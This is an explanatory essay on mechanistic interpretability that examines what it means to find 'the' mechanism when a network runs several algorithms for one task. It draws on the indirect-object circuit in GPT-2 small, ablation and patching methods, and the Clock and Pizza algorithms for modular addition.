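# When a model contains several algorithms for one task: what counts as its mechanism

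## Background: tasks, algorithms and circuits

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, get their values from training on examples. Engineers choose the shape of the formula and the examples, but they don't write the procedure that the trained network follows, and they usually don't know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms".

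That definition assumes that a behaviour has a single algorithm behind it. A trained network can contain several procedures for the same task, and it may add their results, choose between them depending on the input, or keep one as a backup. If it does, it's unclear what it means to claim to have found *the* mechanism of a behaviour. This also matters outside the field, because some arguments for a model's safety rely on such a claim.

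### What a system computes, how, and in which parts

There is more than one way to calculate 18 × 5. The school method works from the right. 5 × 8 is 40, which gives a 0 and a carried 4, and 5 × 1 plus the carried 4 is 9, so the answer is 90. A quicker way is to multiply 18 by ten to get 180, then halve it to get 90. The two methods reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. Either one can run in a person's head, on paper or on a chip.

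"How does it work?" covers several questions, which the computational neuroscientist David Marr separated into three levels in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves (here, multiplication). The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses (carrying, or halving). The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out those steps (in an artificial network, its units and weights).

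A task is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, together with the set of inputs on which someone tests it. Which methods compute the task depends on that set. If the task is "multiply a whole number by 5", both methods compute it, and checking for correct answers can't tell them apart. The halving trick doesn't compute the broader task "multiply any two whole numbers", because it doesn't help with 18 × 7.

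Mistakes can show which of two algorithms was used, even when both give the same correct answer. When multiplying 18 by 5, someone who multiplies digit by digit and forgets to carry gets 50, while someone who multiplies by 10 and forgets to halve gets 180. Ku and colleagues list error patterns among the tools for studying language models at the algorithmic level. They also report a 2024 finding that GPT-4, when counting the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They attribute the difference to the number 30 being more common in ordinary text. GPT-4 was probably not counting the letters one at a time.

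Mixing up the levels can make compatible findings look contradictory. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses Marr's scheme to explain why earlier studies of modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) reached conflicting conclusions. Researchers had compared networks without keeping the levels apart.

An implementation-level description of a neural network is in one sense easy to get, because anyone with the weights can write out every operation the network performs on an input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this trace even amounts to a formal proof that the network produces its output on that input. But the trace is long and unilluminating, which makes it a poor explanation, and it is hard to work out the algorithm's steps from it.

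### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer reads this sum and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, so information about a name near the start of a sentence can reach the end. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

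This picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the embedding and each Attn term is itself a sum over that layer's heads. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.)

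Because the output depends on a sum, two groups of heads can raise the score of the right answer in different ways, or one group can raise it while another lowers it. But the terms in the sum aren't independent, because each component reads a stream that contains everything the earlier layers wrote. Removing an early head can therefore change what later heads do.

### The indirect object identification task

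Several studies of coexisting algorithms use the same small task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

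The main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

The task also shows how easily two different algorithms can get the same score. Wang and colleagues first describe the rule as choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Elsewhere they describe it as three steps: list the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. The two rules always agree on their original sentences, but they can differ when an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", is added between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so the second rule leaves no name to output.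 The model preferred the wrong name on 23% of sentences like this, against under 1% normally. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The model evidently relies on repetition, but it still got most of the sentences that repeated both names right, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how.

### Circuits

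Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean whatever organisation of a model's activations, and of the operations on them, produces a behaviour. Activations are the values that the model's components produce on an input. This definition is loose, and much of the problem is making it more precise. Researchers usually describe a candidate mechanism as a circuit. A model can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a part of that graph that someone proposes is responsible for a behaviour.

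The nodes of a circuit can be whole layers, single heads, neurons, or "features", which are patterns of activity that stand for some concept. Some researchers use a whole dataset to look for the circuit of a task, while others trace a single prompt. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define circuits as *minimal* subgraphs, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for their task has 26 attention heads.

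### Ablation and patching

To run a circuit by itself, a researcher has to decide what the rest of the network should output. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and it has three common forms.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the output's usual average as a kind of constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name belongs in a certain slot but lost which name was repeated. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other input.

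As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is constant, so "removing" a head always means removing it relative to some set of inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later component squares what it reads. Under mean ablation, that component reads 0 and outputs 0, which it never does in normal running. Under resample ablation, it reads +1 or −1 and still outputs 1. The head therefore appears to matter under mean ablation but not under resample ablation. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, the choice of ablation can also reverse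 the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
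4. Repeat for the other components.

A large shift means the component carries information about the landmark's identity. Components that only encode that the text is English have nearly the same value in both runs, so the swap barely changes them. One could find them by patching from an Italian version of the sentence.

The direction of the swap also matters. Noising puts an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a normal activation into an altered run and checks whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising either one alone has no effect. If C needs only one of them, noising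 either one alone has no effect, because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. A researcher who only knocks out parts one at a time could therefore conclude that neither A nor B does anything. A network with a spare procedure poses this difficulty, and Wang and colleagues ran into it when they removed the main heads and backup heads took over.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

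Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that researchers still use. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated, and F(M) is the same average for the full model.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs like the model M, so that the difference between their scores on the task, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. In "Interpretability in the Wild", the model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, or 87% of the model's score. Usage has since shifted somewhat. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit often counts as faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

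A faithful circuit can omit components that also perform the task. Wang and colleagues imagine a model M with two identical circuits, C1 and C2, that run in parallel, either of which is enough for the right answer. C1 alone passes the faithfulness test perfectly, but it fails the completeness test, which requires a circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every set K of components in a proposed circuit C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, where F measures task performance. If C is C1 and K is all of C1, the circuit has nothing left while the model still produces the right answer through C2, so the difference is large.

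The completeness test covers every subset of the circuit's heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Random subsets, and subsets made of one type of head, produced only small gaps. A greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads. It was at least as faithful as the full one, missing the model's score by only 0.1, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. I think this comparison is the most useful result in the validation, because it means that a good faithfulness score is very weak evidence of how many procedures a model has.

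A circuit is minimal if every component in it is necessary. In the two-circuit model, removing any single component has no effect, so the test removes another set of components first. For each component v, there should be a set K such that removing v after K makes a large difference. For example, every part of C1 becomes essential once C2 is removed. All the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

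Researchers use "minimal" in different senses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several grades of minimality. A weak one requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it. A stronger one requires this of every component, though removing several at once might still leave a working circuit. The strongest requires the smallest faithful circuit, which can conflict with completeness. In the two-circuit model, the smallest faithful circuit is C1 or C2 alone, and each omits half of what the model does.

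Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' tests to the way models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin. A larger set of 189 heads, run alone, did better than the intact model, so it didn't match the model's behaviour either.

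### The assumption behind "the circuit"

Researchers commonly speak of "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification), as if there were only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this presupposes a single stable circuit for each pairing of a model with a task, and notes that recent work increasingly challenges this assumption. Researchers usually also assume that the circuit runs a single algorithm.

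A model can have several circuits for a task without having several algorithms, and vice versa. The model with two identical parallel circuits has only one algorithm. A single set of heads could, in principle, multiply some numbers by carrying and others by halving, which would make one circuit and two algorithms.

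## Five things "several algorithms in one model" can mean

Suppose a trained network has two procedures, A and B, for the same task. That could mean any of the following:

1. **Addition.** Both procedures run on every input, and the network sums their outputs.
2. **Selection.** Something about the input decides which procedure runs.
3. **Competition.** Both procedures run, but they push towards different answers.
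4. **Backup.** B acts only if A fails.
5. **One computation with several correct descriptions.** The network runs a single procedure, and "A" and "B" are two accurate accounts of it.

The last pattern doesn't involve two procedures, but it belongs on the list because two researchers who describe different algorithms in the same network could easily conclude that the network has both.

All five patterns concern a single trained network. Two networks can learn different algorithms from the same examples without either containing both. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports both differences between networks and multiple algorithms within one network, in modular addition. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights altered which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel.

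### A two-route example

Some made-up numbers help to tell the patterns apart. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so the network is right whenever the margin is above zero. Everything in the network apart from A and B contributes −1 to the margin, so without them the network always gets the answer wrong.

Under addition, A and B each add 2, and the margin is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. Removing one of them lowers the margin to 1, and removing both lowers it to −1.

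Under backup, A adds 2 and B adds nothing while A is working, so the margin is 1. If a researcher removes A, B adds 2 instead and the margin stays at 1. If the researcher removes B, the margin also stays at 1, because B wasn't contributing. If the researcher removes both, the margin falls to −1.

In both cases, the network is right when intact, right after losing either one of the procedures, and wrong after losing both. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a network that always uses both procedures from one that normally never uses B. Measuring the margin does distinguish them, because losing A lowers it by 2 under addition and leaves it unchanged under backup.

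Under selection, A adds 2 on half of the inputs and B adds 2 on the other half. The margin is 1 on every input. Without A, the margin drops to −1 on A's half and stays at 1 on B's half, so accuracy is 50%.

Under competition, A adds 3 and B subtracts 1, which again gives a margin of 1. Removing A lowers the margin to −2, which is worse than removing both routes. Removing B improves it to 2.

For the fifth pattern, suppose A and B are two descriptions of a single procedure that adds 2. Removing the components that either description refers to removes the whole procedure.

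| Pattern | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 (100% correct) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | −1 (0%) |
| Backup | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | −1 (0%) |
| Selection, averaged over inputs | 1 (100%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | −1 (0%) |
| Competition | 1 (100%) | −2 (0%) | 2 (100%) | −1 (0%) |
| One computation, two descriptions | 1 (100%) | −1 (0%) | −1 (0%) | −1 (0%) |

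The four margins in each row also show whether the routes depend on each other. Statisticians call the relevant quantity the interaction:

interaction = margin(intact) − margin(without A) − margin(without B) + margin(without both)

Under addition this is 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0. It is also 0 under selection and competition, because in all three cases each route contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. Under backup it is −2, because either route alone can raise the margin by 2, but the two together also raise it by only 2. For a single computation it is +2. It would also be +2 for two stages of one procedure, if B works on A's output and neither is useful alone.

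Real networks rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, so removing one route slightly changes how much the others contribute. Routes that add will therefore have an interaction near 0, but rarely exactly 0.

### Addition and backup in a real model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for these dependencies where several components feed into one receiver, and name the cases after logic gates. At an ADDER gate the receiver sums its inputs, at an OR gate any one input is enough, and at an AND gate the receiver needs all of them. In terms of the example, the interaction is zero for ADDER, negative for OR and positive for AND.

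Noising can miss inputs to an OR gate, and denoising can miss inputs to an AND gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the two methods to sort the edges of a circuit. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

They then checked the labels in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For each receiver, they deleted one or two random incoming edges, 30 times, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. At AND gates, deleting two edges did about as much damage as deleting one. At OR gates, deleting one edge did little. At ADDER gates, deleting two did much more damage than deleting one.

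This is what the arithmetic predicts, but the check is partly circular. An edge gets the OR label because noising missed it, which usually means that corrupting it alone had little effect, so it would be surprising if deleting it alone had a large effect. The number of gates of each kind also depended on how Chen and colleagues searched for the circuit. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while a method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges, so we can't tell from these counts how much of GPT-2 small consists of spare parts.

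The OR gates they found also don't show that the model has two algorithms. Nearly all the edges into an OR gate came from components that do the same job, such as several heads that all copy the name, so these components look like several copies of one step.

Removal experiments can fail to distinguish an OR gate from a backup. Suppose that A and B both run all the time and each outputs 2, but a later component caps their total at 2. The margins are 1, 1, 1 and −1, exactly as under backup. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure B's output in the intact network, which is 2 under the cap and 0 under backup.

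A component's direct effect is what its own output does to the logits while every other component keeps its normal value. Its total effect also includes how later components respond. In the backup example, A has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.

That mismatch has another possible cause, which *The Hydra Effect* calls erasure. If B subtracts whatever A adds, removing A changes nothing, just as under backup, but because A had no net benefit. Backup and erasure both seem to occur in the 7-billion-parameter language model that *The Hydra Effect* examined in 2023. Removing an attention layer often led a later one to contribute more, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so it would be wrong to credit all of that recovery to backup.

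Partial compensation also makes addition and backup harder to distinguish in the example. If B makes up 70% of the loss when A disappears, the margin falls from 1 to 0.4. This drop of 0.6 lies between the drop of 2 under addition and 0 under perfect backup.

### Selection, and what averaging hides

Averages can make selection look like addition. In the table, selection gives average margins of 1, 0, 0 and −1. A weaker form of addition, in which A and B each add only 1 on every input, gives the same averages. Only the margins on individual inputs distinguish the two. Losing A lowers the margin by 1 on every input under weak addition, whereas under selection it lowers the margin by 2 on half of the inputs and doesn't change it on the rest.

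Psychologists ran into this problem while studying how young children add. For about 15 years the accepted account was the "min" model, in which a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". If children do this, the time they take should rise linearly with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America found this pattern in individual children as well as in groups.

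In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Robert Siegler describes how his 1987 study overturned this account. He measured solution times as usual, but also used the children's reports of how they had solved each problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, they fitted the min model again, but the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three.

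Children's reports about their own thinking could be unreliable, so Siegler checked them against the solution times. On trials where children said they had used the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variation in times, more than it explained in the pooled data. On trials where they reported another strategy, it always explained less than 40%. Because the model fit the average well, researchers had concluded that children consistently used the min strategy, when they used it only about a third of the time.

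The children's choices depended partly on the problem. They used the min strategy more often on 9 + 1, where it takes one count instead of ten. They counted from one more often on 5 + 5, where the min strategy saves less and starting from an arbitrary number is harder for a young child. Siegler's computer model of this process also chooses partly at random, and is more likely to pick a strategy with a better record of speed and accuracy. A child could therefore solve the same problem in different ways on different days. A standard transformer with fixed weights can vary much less in this way, because the same text produces essentially the same activations each time. If it selects between algorithms, the selection has to depend on the text.

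Circuit researchers have no equivalent of the children's reports, but they can trace prompts one at a time instead of pooling them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this for the indirect object task and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. An important name-copying head appeared in both clusters but received different signals about which name to copy. This looks like selection, but the evidence is incomplete. Franco and colleagues regard their descriptions of the signals as suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them, and Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on the other's prompts.

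That test matters because a search can return different circuits for reasons unrelated to selection. In the two-route example, a circuit that contains only A is right on the half of the inputs that A handles and wrong on the other half. If two circuits differ only because the search kept different redundant components, each should work on both halves.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their version of the test can detect selection when it is present. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue told the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two cues in those models differed in both structure and function. This makes it more informative that the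 same test found no difference in function between circuits for common and rare words.

Averaging over individuals causes a similar problem to averaging over trials. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* concerns a standard model of how people judge similarity, which represents things as points in a space, with similar things close together. The model often fits a group's average judgements very well even when it fits none of the people in the group. Similarly, a researcher who pools results from ten separately trained networks could describe an algorithm that none of them runs.

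### Competition

If removing a route improves the margin, that is a sign that it competes with the others. GPT-2 small has competing components. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) explains that the model's name-mover heads raise the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task, while its negative name-mover heads lower it.

But the margin can't show whether B promotes a different answer. B could subtract 1 by raising a wrong answer's logit or by lowering the right one's, and only the first is competition in the sense used here. A researcher needs to measure the two logits separately to tell which happened. The negative name movers write in the opposite direction to the name movers, so they look more like a part of the same procedure that limits its output than a competing algorithm.

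If B pushes towards the wrong answer, we can also ask what makes it an algorithm *for the task*. A procedure that is wrong on every input doesn't compute the task. However, two procedures can agree on most inputs and disagree on a few. "Choose the name that isn't the subject" and "remove the repeated names" agree on ordinary indirect object sentences, but can give different answers when an extra sentence repeats a name. In a network that ran both, their effects would add on the ordinary sentences and could compete on the others. So whether two procedures add or compete can depend on which inputs the researcher includes in the task.

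### One computation, two descriptions

A chip that stores numbers in binary can test whether a number is even by checking whether its last digit is 0. We can describe this as reading the last binary digit or as finding the remainder after dividing by 2. Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to the same operation, so no experiment could disable the digit check and leave the remainder calculation working.

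In the two-route example, this pattern has the same margins as a single procedure with two stages. A researcher can tell them apart by checking which components each description refers to, since two stages occupy different components (or the same components at different token positions). If A and B are two procedures, some intervention should break one and spare the other. Finding such an intervention is good evidence that there are two, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that there is only one, because the researcher may have looked at parts that were too large.

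### Which measurement separates which patterns

| Measurement | What it separates | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact network | Nothing | All five patterns |
| Accuracy after removing A, B and both | Selection, competition and a single computation, given the numbers used above | Addition or backup |
| Average margin after the same removals | Addition from backup | Selection or weak addition |
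| Margin on each input after the same removals | Selection from weak addition | Backup or a capped sum |
| Each route's output in the intact network | Backup from a capped sum | Whether two active routes run different algorithms |
| Logit of each answer separately | A rival answer from a brake | Whether the rival is right on other inputs |
| Each circuit run on the other circuit's inputs | Selection from accidents of the search | Whether circuits that both work run the same algorithm |

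Accuracy distinguishes the second row from competition only because of the numbers chosen. If A adds 3 and B adds 0.5, the network is wrong without A and right without B, which is also the result under competition. The margins still differ, because removing B lowers the margin here but raises it under competition.

### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can do the same job. In the genetic code, for example, different three-letter codons can stand for the same amino acid. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy occurs throughout biology. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* contrasts it with redundancy in the engineering sense, which means having copies of the same part, such as two engines on a boat. A boat with sails and oars is degenerate because either can move it.

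Degeneracy can fit more than one of the five patterns. A boat with sails and oars is an example of addition if the crew rows with the sails up, selection if they row only on windless days, and backup if they row only after the mast breaks.

Biologists also apply the word to differences between individuals. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes Eve Marder's work on the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of neurons produces in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Two simulated networks with very different ion channels and synapses produced the same rhythm, and recordings from real animals showed a similar rhythm despite differences in structure. This resembles two neural networks that learn different algorithms for one task, but it doesn't show that any one animal has two ways to make the rhythm.

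Biologists can study an organism by removing two things at once, much as circuit researchers do with a model. *Genetic analysis of a drosophila neural cell adhesion molecule* describes an example in fruit flies. Flies that lack fasciclin I, a protein that helps nerve fibres stick together, survive and have no gross defects in the nervous system. Flies with a mutation in another gene, abl, also develop a central nervous system without gross defects, but embryos with both mutations have major defects. One gene might act as a backup for the other, or both might contribute all the time, with enough to spare that the fly can lose either one. Like accuracy, "no gross defects" is too coarse a measure to distinguish these possibilities. Doing so would require finer measurements of flies that lack only one of the two.

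## Clock and Pizza: two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition, in which 10 + 3 gives 1 if the modulus is 12, has become a standard test case for working out what a small transformer does. Researchers have described two main algorithms for it, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza algorithm averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle.

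A well-trained network can get every sum right with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The two algorithms differ in their intermediate steps and in the mistakes the network makes when a researcher removes part of it.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After first memorising those pairs, the network learned a general method. To add a and b, it works as follows:

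1. **Place each number on a circle.** The embedding of a contains the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers run round the circle in order, as on a clock. If k is 5, each step from one number to the next moves five places.
2. **Add the angles.** The network computes the point at angle w(a+b), using two identities from school trigonometry:
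   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. **Score every candidate answer c.** The score is cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. **Repeat at several frequencies and add the scores.**

Step 2 requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. A layer of weights can only add its inputs in fixed proportions, but an attention head can multiply. It multiplies the information it copies from each token by an attention weight that depends on the numbers in the prompt. Nanda and colleagues found that two of their network's four heads did this, each at a single frequency.

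Step 4 is there because a single frequency leaves near-ties. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1, but an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but −0.56 at k = 52.

The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of their cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits increased the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). Keeping only these five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network computed was slightly harmful to the task.

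### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what happens if a network can't use attention to multiply. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A has constant attention, so it gives both numbers the same fixed weight whatever they are. It still learns the task perfectly, and this is the method they propose for it:

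1. **Place each number on a circle,** as in the Clock algorithm.
2. **Average the two points.** The midpoint is
   cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))
3. **Double the midpoint's angle.** This gives
   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))
4. **Score every candidate answer c.** The score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The modulus-12 case can be pictured on a clock face. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies near the rim, where the hour hand points at half past six. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies near the centre, on the half-past-twelve side. Both pairs sum to 1 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one such line, and the region around it looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

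Doubling the angle merges the two slices. Measured clockwise from twelve, the hour hand is at 15° at half past twelve and at 195° at half past six. Doubling these angles gives 30° and 390°, which are both the one o'clock position.

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This factor depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. The right answer still scores highest in both cases, but its lead over the nearest wrong answer shrinks from about 0.13 to about 0.03. For 1 + 7 the factor is zero, because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9. In these cases every answer scores zero, so the algorithm cannot choose between them. If the modulus is odd, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, no two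 numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough for the problem to remain.

Pizza doesn't need to multiply its inputs, because absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately. Zhong and colleagues' derivation relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Their simplest version computes

α = |cos(wa) + cos(wb)|/2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)|/2

as the horizontal coordinate of the new point, and gets the vertical coordinate, β, from the same formula with the axes turned by 45°. For 6 + 7 this gives a point at about 27°. That isn't exactly 30°, but it is nearer to one o'clock than to any other hour, so the answer is right. For 10 + 3 it gives a point in the same direction, about a quarter as far out.

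An MLP can easily compute absolute values. The neurons in these networks apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

### How the MLP doubles the angle

Real networks don't use the simple two-term formula. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues analyze a related network without attention and print the weights of the 44 hidden units that serve one of its circles. Together, these units turn an angle t into very nearly 8 cos(2t + 2), which contains the doubled angle. But the weights look irregular, and printing them doesn't explain why the units add up to this function.

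In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied another constant-attention transformer, with modulus 59, and found an explanation for why midpoints on opposite sides of the centre lead to the same answer. Each neuron has a preferred direction. It is active when the midpoint lies on its side of the centre, and most active when the midpoint lies exactly in that direction. When active, it raises the logits of answers at twice its preferred angle. On the clock face, neurons that prefer 15° and 195° would both favour one o'clock, because 30° and 390° are the same direction.

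The layer's output adds up neurons whose preferred directions are spread fairly evenly round the circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

(This leaves out the distance factor, which is the same for every neuron.) A real layer approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the approximation was off by 3–5%, depending on the frequency.

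They also used this account to prove upper limits on the layer's error without running it on every input. These limits were between 48% and 70%, far above the real error, but a limit below 100% means the account captures something about the weights rather than only describing the outputs after the fact.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the account requires. In those 100 networks, the approximation error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

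### Evidence from the trained networks

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between Clock and Pizza into two measurements.

*Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in either input's embedding. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. It is 100% if the two gradients always point the same way. In the Pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b, and vice versa.

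*Distance irrelevance* concerns the logit of the correct answer. It is the typical spread of that logit among pairs that are the same distance apart, divided by its spread over all pairs:

distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

This measure is 0 if the logit depends only on distance, as expected for Pizza, and close to 1 if distance gives no information about the logit.

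Zhong and colleagues also tried a more direct intervention, *circle isolation*. A network's embeddings contain several circles, one for each frequency, and each circle occupies two principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most). They kept two components at a time, deleted the rest, and ran the network on what was left.

| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
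|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first six components only | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was left, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b, as Pizza predicts, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on distance. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits for each of the three isolated circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

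I find the circle isolation result the most convincing, because the gradient result was close to inevitable. With constant attention, nearly everything Model A computes depends on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients have to be nearly equal. Nearly equal gradients are good evidence against Clock, but many other algorithms that start by adding the embeddings would also produce them.

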